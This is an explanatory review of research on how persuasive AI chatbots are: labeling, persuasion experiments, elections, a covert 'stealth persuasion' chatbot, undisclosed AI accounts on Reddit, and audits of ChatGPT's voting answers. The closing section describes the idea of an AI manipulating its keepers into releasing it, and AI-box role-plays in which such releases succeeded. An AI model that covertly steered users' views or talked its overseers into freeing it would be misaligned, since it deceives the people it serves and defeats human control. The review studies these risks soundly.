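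Recent versions of psychological inoculation teach people to recognise manipulative techniques in general. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made 90-second videos about techniques such as emotional language and false choices, and ran some as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they asked viewers to name the technique in a sample post. Viewers were right about five percentage points more often than a control group. Naming a technique in a quiz is easier than noticing it in an argument you want to believe, so the videos may protect people less in ordinary life.

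Training can help people resist misinformation, but the effect fades. Maertens and colleagues (2021) tested a game in which players produce fake news, and found that its effect lasted at least three months when players were tested regularly but disappeared within two months when they weren't. In larger experiments with 11,759 people, published in 2025, Maertens and colleagues found that training with texts and videos could work for a month, that the effect of games wore off sooner, and that reminders helped.

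The main criticism of inoculation is that it makes people distrust everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of two inoculation games and found that players became more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true from false. Suppose a game reduces belief in true headlines from 70% to 60%, and in false ones from 40% to 30%. If 95 of every 100 headlines are true, players reject 19 more true headlines for each additional false one they reject. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) argued that because most people see little misinformation, helping them accept reliable news would do more good than making them warier.

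### Labels on AI-written messages

A label could warn readers about a new medium without their needing any training. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated or manipulated content, and two American bills from 2023 would have introduced similar rules but did not pass, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026) tested whether labels weaken persuasion. The researchers recruited 1,725 Americans in July 2024 and analysed the answers of the 1,601 who passed an attention check. GPT-4o had written a message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message, and rated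 their support again. The researchers randomly told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label therefore probably removed less than a fifth of the effect, if any, although about nine in ten people who saw a label believed it. Messages with the AI label moved people 1.04 points less than those with the human label, but this difference could easily be due to chance. But among older people, the AI label reduced the effect by about three points compared with the human label.

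The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views. They also described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured readers. Every participant read a message, so part of the 9.74 points may reflect a wish to please the researchers, though that effect should be similar whatever the label.

Labeling a message as AI-generated can lower people's opinion of it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive, or liked vaccine messages less, when a label attributed them to AI. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. Gallegos and colleagues note, however, that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily predict whether it changes their views.

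Readers learn from an AI label who wrote a message but not what the message is meant to achieve. Knowing the aim seems to matter more, since participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* were persuaded less when they knew that a chatbot was meant to persuade them. The persuasion knowledge model would predict this, because people discount a message when they recognise an attempt to sell them something.

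### When the persuader learns too

Radio and banner advertising changed slowly enough for audiences and lawmakers to respond. An AI company can change how its chatbot argues within days, and can test thousands of variations on its users. If the effect of any new format halves every two years as people get used to it, a persuader who introduces a new format every ten years gets, on average, 28% of the original effect, while one who introduces a new format every month gets 99%.

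That calculation assumes that people learn about each format separately, but they can also learn about the source. Google's users seem to have learned how much to trust its advertisements in general. If people stopped listening to unfamiliar chatbots, a new style of argument would not help the persuader, but people would also ignore the honest ones.

Persuaders who want to keep an audience have to be useful most of the time. This limits how often they can deceive people, but not how much harm each deception can do. If an assistant gives a woman 99 honest tips worth £10 each and then tells her a lie that costs her £900, she is still £90 better off than if she had ignored everything it said. A deceiver could choose when to tell that lie, and the 99 honest tips would have given her good reason to believe it.

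Software can also adapt to new forms of persuasion on people's behalf. Engineers have retrained spam filters for more than 20 years as spammers changed their wording, so most people never have to become good at recognising spam. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI that talks like a rambling grandmother and has kept fraudsters on the phone for up to 40 minutes. Daisy works by wasting a human fraudster's time, so it would achieve much less against automated calls.

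Linegar and colleagues (2024) had a language model write articles that warned American voters about false election rumours. Readers believed the rumours less, and the effect was still there a week later.

These defences require people to trust whoever runs them, and whoever runs a filter controls what its users see. In van de Rijt's experiment, controlling what people saw steered their choices more than faking popularity did. Before 1933, German radio kept Nazi propaganda off the air, but a change of government was enough to reverse that.

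## How persuasive are AI systems in controlled experiments?

Researchers first compared messages written by language models with messages written by ordinary people, and mostly found no difference. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a review by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models were more persuasive, using short messages that 24 models wrote on ten American policy issues and a survey experiment with 25,982 people. The average message moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and each extra point took a model more than twice as large. None of the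 models significantly beat messages written by the researchers. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 people, that compared AI with humans directly. AI was ahead by 0.02 SD, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But results differed between the studies far more than chance would explain, and the average mixed single messages by GPT-3 with whole conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is a poor guide to newer systems.

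### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 models instructed to argue for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 positions, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two rounds without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes.

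Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features in the same experiments, such as the model's training and its instructions, and estimated the effect of each. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, from the version published in *Science*.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message by it | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
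| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| A reward model added to open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. The researchers designed their own form of post-training, using a reward model trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the 2024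 version of GPT-4o, and anyone with modest resources could use the same method.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried eight instructions based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model to present facts worked best. Two others, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing is a doorstep method that relies on listening and sharing personal experiences.

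In the *Levers* experiments, personal information helped least. The researchers gave some models the user's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on nine further facts such as age and party, but no method of personalisation gained more than one point. Most scholars accept that microtargeting works, according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, which compares debates in which the model did or did not have personal facts about its opponent. However, Hölbling and colleagues list only 300 people for each of that study's comparisons, far too few to detect a gain of half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear gain from interaction either. The *Levers* experiments did find such a gain, but they were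 very large and found it with two different models.

The researchers then used machine learning to estimate the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training, instruction and personal information. The estimated effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with the position.

### The cost in accuracy

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A language model with web search, whose scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of settings, the chatbots made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of these were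 inaccurate.

Making false claims doesn't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. Perhaps a chatbot that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones. A company that trains a chatbot only to persuade might therefore end up with an inaccurate one without intending it to lie.

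### Three national elections

Opinions of presidential candidates moved less than opinions of policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two, and then placed themselves on the scale again.

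*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbots moved people 2 to 3 points towards the candidate they argued for, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than the candidate's supporters. *The Doctor Will See You Now* reports that the chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, while the chatbot supporting Trump moved Harris voters by 1.5 points. In Massachusetts, chatbots arguing about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs had effects above ten points. Voters had presumably heard much more about Trump than about psychedelics, and ordinary campaigning also works better on ballot measures than on candidates.

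Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, each candidate's support was 2 to 3 percentage points higher among people who had talked to that candidate's chatbot than among people who had talked to the rival's. The gap was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. These gaps combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so each chatbot alone had a smaller effect. In Canada, for example, the share choosing Mark Carney rose 5 points during conversations with his chatbot.

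In Canada, the chatbot supporting Carney's rival, Pierre Poilievre, raised his vote by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, the same instruction made no detectable difference to how people said they would vote, and neither did removing personalisation. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported their rivals.

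### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled, well-paid human persuaders. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, a program matched each participant with an AI or a human for a typed conversation about one of ten British policies, and participants were not told which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

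The human persuaders came from several groups:

- Random laypeople were ordinary members of an online survey panel.
- Tournament winners were the top 10% or so of 1,154 panel members who had competed at persuading people over four rounds.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies that every group argued for, and had about eight hours of paid research.
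- Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The last three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
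| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's effect was about 13 points. Among people who opposed the policy at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The few individuals who did better than AI had results no better than luck would produce among so many people. The humans within each group differed little in persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. In typed conversations between strangers, then, AI has achieved superhuman persuasion in the modest sense that it did better than the most skilled humans tested.

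The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, look up how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. The gap between them and the AI, measured within the same experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools the experiments.) But the debaters' own improvement was only about one point and could have been chance.

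Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers restricted some of the AIs to roughly the debaters' speed and length, those AIs lost their lead over the coached debaters (the difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AIs did have more chances to make their case, because their conversations averaged 6.4 rounds, against 4.7 for the coached debaters.

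The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Eighteen canvassers from the firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more and people who talked to a canvasser about 7p more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. At most £1 was at stake, however, so the result doesn't show how people would respond if asked to set up a monthly direct debit.

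### Does the effect flatten as claims are added?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's persuasive advantage over humans to how much information it provides. The unrestricted AIs made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans. The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, about twice as much as it lowered their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood.

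This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody varied the number of claims alone. Slower, shorter messages also give people more time to think of objections, so the apparent effect of making more claims might come from something else, such as giving listeners less chance to argue back.

The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount to the effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims (37 × 37/12). At the AI's usual length per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words, or about 25 minutes of uninterrupted reading, while the conversations now last 14 minutes. A chatbot could pack its claims more tightly, but readers would eventually stop taking them in. So more claims alone probably can't raise the effect much further in a short conversation.

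The ceiling also depends on why the number of claims matters, and Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell which of three explanations is right. Each claim might add a little evidence, in which case each new claim should add less as the best arguments run out. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. A persuader who knew people well enough could then pick that argument straight away, but the tiny gains from personalisation suggest that current models can't. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

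The last explanation would suggest that epistemic vigilance worked poorly in these conversations. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People can in principle inspect and reject a factual claim, but few can do so for 37 claims in 14 minutes.

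### Starting opinions and newer models

An average effect understates how far a chatbot can move people who disagree with it, because people who already agree have less room to move. Someone who starts at 80 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most 20 points. In the *Levers* experiments, the effect averaged 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who disagreed at first. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points for people who started a quarter of the way up the range of opinions and 3.7 for those who started three-quarters of the way up. But even the largest estimate, 26.5 points, would only bring someone who started at 25 to about the middle of the scale.

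It is harder to establish whether newer models are more persuasive. Among open models that had received identical post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times more computing power added 1.8 points to the persuasive effect. Among commercial models, they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), which were probably much larger. They project that using a hundred times more computing power than the leading models of early 2025 would add only 3.2 points if training methods stayed the same.

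Training methods change, and earlier estimates of the ceiling on AI persuasion have not held up well. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text and stuck to the topic. The best models already did both perfectly, so the researchers expected little further gain from size and put the ceiling for single messages at about 12 points. They warned that training a model to persuade might raise it. A year later, three methods the 2024 study had not tested (conversation, post-training and better instructions) had all produced gains, and the estimate for the best combination was 15.9 points.

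AI's effect of about 13 points in the 2026 experiments was higher than the average for the 2025 models, but the issues, the control group and the instructions all differed, so the gap doesn't measure progress. The newest models in the 2026 experiments, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early that year, and the experiments can't show how persuasive later models would be.

### How long the effects last

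Much of the effect fades within weeks. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, close to the third that remained in the American election study. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

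The decline seems to be steep at first and then slow. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but 14% of the AI's effect remained. People may quickly forget most of the arguments and remember one or two. The effect on donations did not appear to last. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group.

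The follow-up helps with a common worry about survey experiments, that participants say what they think the researchers want to hear, because few people would keep doing this for ten months. It may still account for part of the immediate effect, since it would fade just as the effect of a forgotten argument does. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would restore the lost points or raise the effect above its initial level.

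### What the experiments leave out

All the conversations were typed, and the program stopped people from pasting in prepared text, both of which may exaggerate AI's lead. If the lead comes from producing text quickly, it should shrink in speech. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater could say about 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54, and a talking AI would have to keep to about the same pace to be understood. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled listening added nothing to conversations over video, so a human face may help less than canvassers hope.

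The participants were paid volunteers who read long messages about policy for a quarter of an hour. People who would never sign up for this might respond differently, and they would also be hard to reach. Some of the issues also suited persuasion. The first *Levers* experiment used positions with moderate public support, and in 2026 the debaters chose the positions they thought they could argue best. The smaller effects on opinions of Trump and Harris are probably a better guide to how persuasive AI is when people have already made up their minds.

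Each participant also heard only one side. In an election, a voter who had talked to one party's chatbot could then talk to the other's, or to a relative, and Vargiu and Nai point out that people can ignore sources they don't like. Two equally persuasive chatbots might largely cancel each other out, as rival campaigns do. A one-sided conversation is more realistic when a topic has no organised opposition or a user consults only one assistant.

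Finally, the persuaders and their listeners were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so AI may not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor. Someone who has consulted a chatbot every day for a year is also familiar with it, and a single 14-minute conversation can't measure how much that familiarity would add to its persuasiveness.

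## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

In experiments, people agree to argue with a chatbot. Most people who open one in daily life want help with something like an email or a recipe, so a persuader would have to work its arguments into conversations about other things. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether that works by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

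Eight weeks of subtle persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla's explanation is that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, whereas a survey experiment assigns participants to one. He concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy.

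One open conversation could move the participants' views a good deal, so those views were not fixed. Timing doesn't explain much of the gap between the open conversation and the stealth chatbot. The open conversation came at the end, when some of the stealth chatbot's arguments were weeks old, but even if only 40% of the conversation's effect had lasted, that would still be 0.14 SD, four times the stealth chatbot's effect.

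The average has two possible explanations, though. The hidden arguments may have barely worked on anyone, or they may have worked about as well as open ones while only one user in ten ever raised the policy, which would also give an average of roughly 0.036 SD. If the second is right, the effect would be larger for a topic that people bring up every day, such as their health or the cost of living. The trial covered one economic policy, one chatbot and eight weeks. The chatbot also argued only when the subject arose, while a less scrupulous developer could have a chatbot steer the conversation there, at the risk of annoying users.

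### Who replies to a chatbot?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting somebody's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still (Simon 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar argument. People in experiments have volunteered to read long, dense messages, whereas a doorstep canvasser must first get people to listen. Volunteering also suggests that the participants don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

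Several campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, which produced some figures on voters' attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a campaign loads a language model with approved material and the model then texts each voter, who can reply or ignore it. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used such a system, as did clients of Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm. The table compares their own figures with those from a Meta advertisement in which Chen, Kalla and colleagues offered a one-dollar reward for a chatbot conversation.

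| Attempt | Contacts | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement with a reward | 8,253 people | 73 | 0.9% |
| Vector Political's texts | over 3 million messages | over 35,000 | about 1.2% |
| Parsi's texts | 23,000 messages | about 400 | 1.7% |

A simple sum shows what this does to a large laboratory effect. Suppose a campaign texts 10,000 people, 1.7% of them reply, and a conversation changes the minds of 10% of those who do. That makes 170 conversations and 17 changed minds. If half of the effect survives, eight or nine people still hold the new view a month later:

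0.10 × 0.017 × 0.5 = 0.00085, or about 0.09 percentage points across everyone contacted

Two of these inputs are generous. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect remained after a month, and far less after ten months in their later experiments. David Rand, a co-author of the experiments on national elections, did tell the news agency AFP that about half remained after a month in Britain, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The other input, a ten-point shift, is typical for opinions on policies, not on well-known candidates. On the other hand, Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, though that includes the gaps between messages.

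The result, one person in about 1,200, is in the same range as the one voter in 800 that ordinary campaign contact may win late in an election. The response figures measure only reach, though Tadepalli takes them as a sign that AI texting didn't work. No campaign has reported comparing the voters it texted with similar voters who got no texts.

A larger change in people's opinions also doesn't always lead to a larger change in what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated. The chatbot that changes the most opinions might therefore not be the one that wins a campaign the most votes.

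### What does a changed mind cost?

Low response rates matter less if contact is cheap. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, a campaign spending $1 million would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000. That is a useful advantage, but much smaller than one might expect from software that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

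Most of the cost comes from finding people who will talk. In the texting example, it takes about 1,200 texts to produce one lasting change of mind, so each change would cost about $59 at 5 cents per text and twice that at 10 cents. Making the chatbot's replies free would hardly lower the cost. Doubling either the response rate or the effect of each conversation would halve it.

The estimate of $48 to $75 is also somewhat dated, because the chatbot in that study ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*. Newer models have been more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Chen and colleagues found Claude models the most persuasive of those they tested and Grok the least. If newer models change more minds per conversation, the cost per voter should have fallen, provided people are as willing to talk to them.

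### Trust and the other side's messages

Tadepalli argues that participants in experiments treat the AI as a trusted source by default, while strangers on the internet do not. Campaigns may also lose some goodwill simply by using AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed people in the United States and Britain about political outreach and report penalties for trying to persuade and for using AI to do it.

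It is less clear that suspicion makes people resist the arguments themselves. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which tested British participants in July 2026, disclosing the aim to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested whether an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories, the same kind of warning made no detectable difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points among people who had been warned, about 1.8 points less than in the standard version, with an uncertainty range from about six points less to slightly more. The AI became much less persuasive when it was instructed to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. The two studies dealt with different subjects, and people who believe in a conspiracy may already expect an argument.

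Users of Kalla's chatbot had no warning to discount what it told them, so its stealth should, if anything, have made it more persuasive. Its small effect is therefore more likely due to lack of attention than lack of trust.

Some voters confide in these systems. Santalucia described a woman who knew she was texting a digital assistant. After 30 to 45 minutes, she told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone about. He sells the service, so he had reason to pick a striking case. Parsi's campaign received the full text of every conversation, and he used it to phone voters who disagreed with him. Chatbots may help campaigns more by showing them whom to call than by persuading voters.

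Rival messages would shrink the effect further, since the opponent can buy advertisements and a chatbot too.

### Did AI move the midterms?

Spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in the 2026 campaign, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Most of the ads came from Republicans. One showed James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won his race, and Democrats won in most of the country.

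Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, the side that sent most of them should have done better than the polls predicted. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This inference is weak, because polls miss for many reasons. People who answer pollsters differ from those who don't, and pollsters have to guess who will turn out. If AI advertising gained Republicans half a point while other polling errors understated Democrats by four and a half, the polls would still have underestimated Democrats by four points. Polls taken in late October would also include the effect of any advertisement that voters had seen by then.

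The same reasoning would imply that AI texts worked, because the campaigns that CBS News described as using them were Democratic and Democrats did unexpectedly well. That conclusion is no more justified. The election does make a very large effect from AI advertising unlikely, since a five- or ten-point advantage for the party that paid for about 90% of it would have been hard to miss. But the election can't rule out an effect of half a point, let alone 0.09, which would take a very large field experiment to detect.

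These advertisements also provide little evidence about chatbots. They were mostly altered pictures and videos that couldn't answer a viewer's questions, and some showed scenes too absurd to believe.

### Covert campaigns

Foreign governments have had access to the same models, and the known influence operations reached few people. OpenAI's first report on such operations, in 2024, covered five. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli notes that many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

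The pattern was similar before the midterms. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Another firm, Alethea, tracked a Russian operation that targeted American, Israeli and French elections at once, using more than 50 fake accounts, 150,000 posts and over 1,000 bots. In October, OpenAI reported that a campaign linked to Iran had published about 100 articles under invented names, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the election.

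Companies can report only the operations they catch, and they may miss the most skilful ones. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some interference comes to light much later, and that its targets have reason to keep quiet about it. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher there, pointed out that a small operation can spread much further if an influencer or politician shares its content. That would overcome the problems of attention and trust.

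Covert AI accounts can go unexposed for months. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes 34 undisclosed AI accounts that University of Zurich researchers ran on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. From November 2024 to March 2025 the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, tailored to the AI's guesses about each user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. The researchers told the moderators only after the study had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers' draft paper was withdrawn, so there is no reliable estimate of how many minds they changed. The forum's users had also asked to hear arguments, unlike most people on social media.

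### Voters who ask the chatbot

Kalla's explanation doesn't cover people who start the political conversation themselves. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to vote is already paying attention and probably trusts it somewhat. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics.

*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the best evidence on what chatbots tell voters. Before the midterms, the researchers had 160 people in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT a set of election questions from their own accounts. They repeated this with 167 people a week after the vote. Each person asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off.

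Before the election, ChatGPT picked a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions such as "I care most about my cost of living. Who should I vote for?" Afterwards, when the questions asked whom the person *should have* voted for, it picked one in 34 of 616, or 5.5%. Most of those picks were Democrats, and they were just as common with memory off. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense caused the increase. Before the election, 78% of the answers about voting cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards.

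A chatbot can favour one side without naming a candidate. Two other AI models rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). Answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party when memory was on, by 0.10 SD before the election and 0.08 SD after it, though the second difference could be due to chance. This would tend to reinforce people's existing views, and its effects would largely cancel out across a divided electorate. Answers to a set of news questions leaned towards the Democratic side by nearly a point for all users. But the AI models that rated the answers may be biased themselves, and an accurate account of the news can favour one party.

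The audit is preliminary and didn't measure whether any answer changed a participant's mind. The researchers also supplied the questions, so the audit doesn't show how many voters would have asked them. The closest figure comes from participants asking ChatGPT what it knew about them. In the round before the vote, 41% of them got a reply that mentioned earlier chats on political subjects, and in the round after it, half did.

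With an audience of that size, chatbots could have a larger effect than texting. Suppose 20% of voters asked a chatbot about a race, its answers moved them two points in the same direction, and half of that shift lasted. The average shift across all voters would be 0.2 points, more than twice the result for texting, without anyone paying to reach them. The company that runs the chatbot would be best placed to slant its answers, deliberately or by accident.

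Campaigns are already trying to influence these answers. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots didn't recognise his election as a real one. He set up profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of elections, to get the election listed. Ballotpedia was a sensible choice because ChatGPT cited it in 38% of its answers in Princeton's first audit. In a Scottish election, a chatbot made the opposite error and suggested a candidate who didn't exist to a voter.

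## Could a far more capable intelligence manipulate people almost without limit?

Today's chatbots can out-argue skilled humans in typed conversations, though their persuasive effect mostly fades and few people start such conversations. Some writers expect a much more capable system to face no such limits, but their claims vary in strength. Altman made the mildest claim in a 2023 post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces in full. He wrote that superhuman persuasion "may lead to some very strange outcomes", but did not name any.

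In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among six "superpowers" that an AI might develop. An AI with this power could recruit human supporters, sway governments or persuade its keepers to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than 20 years, presented the strongest version of this idea in a 2002 dialogue in which one speaker says that "Humans are not secure". In role-plays where a confined AI tries to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, people playing the AI have sometimes succeeded, but these were informal games with few players.

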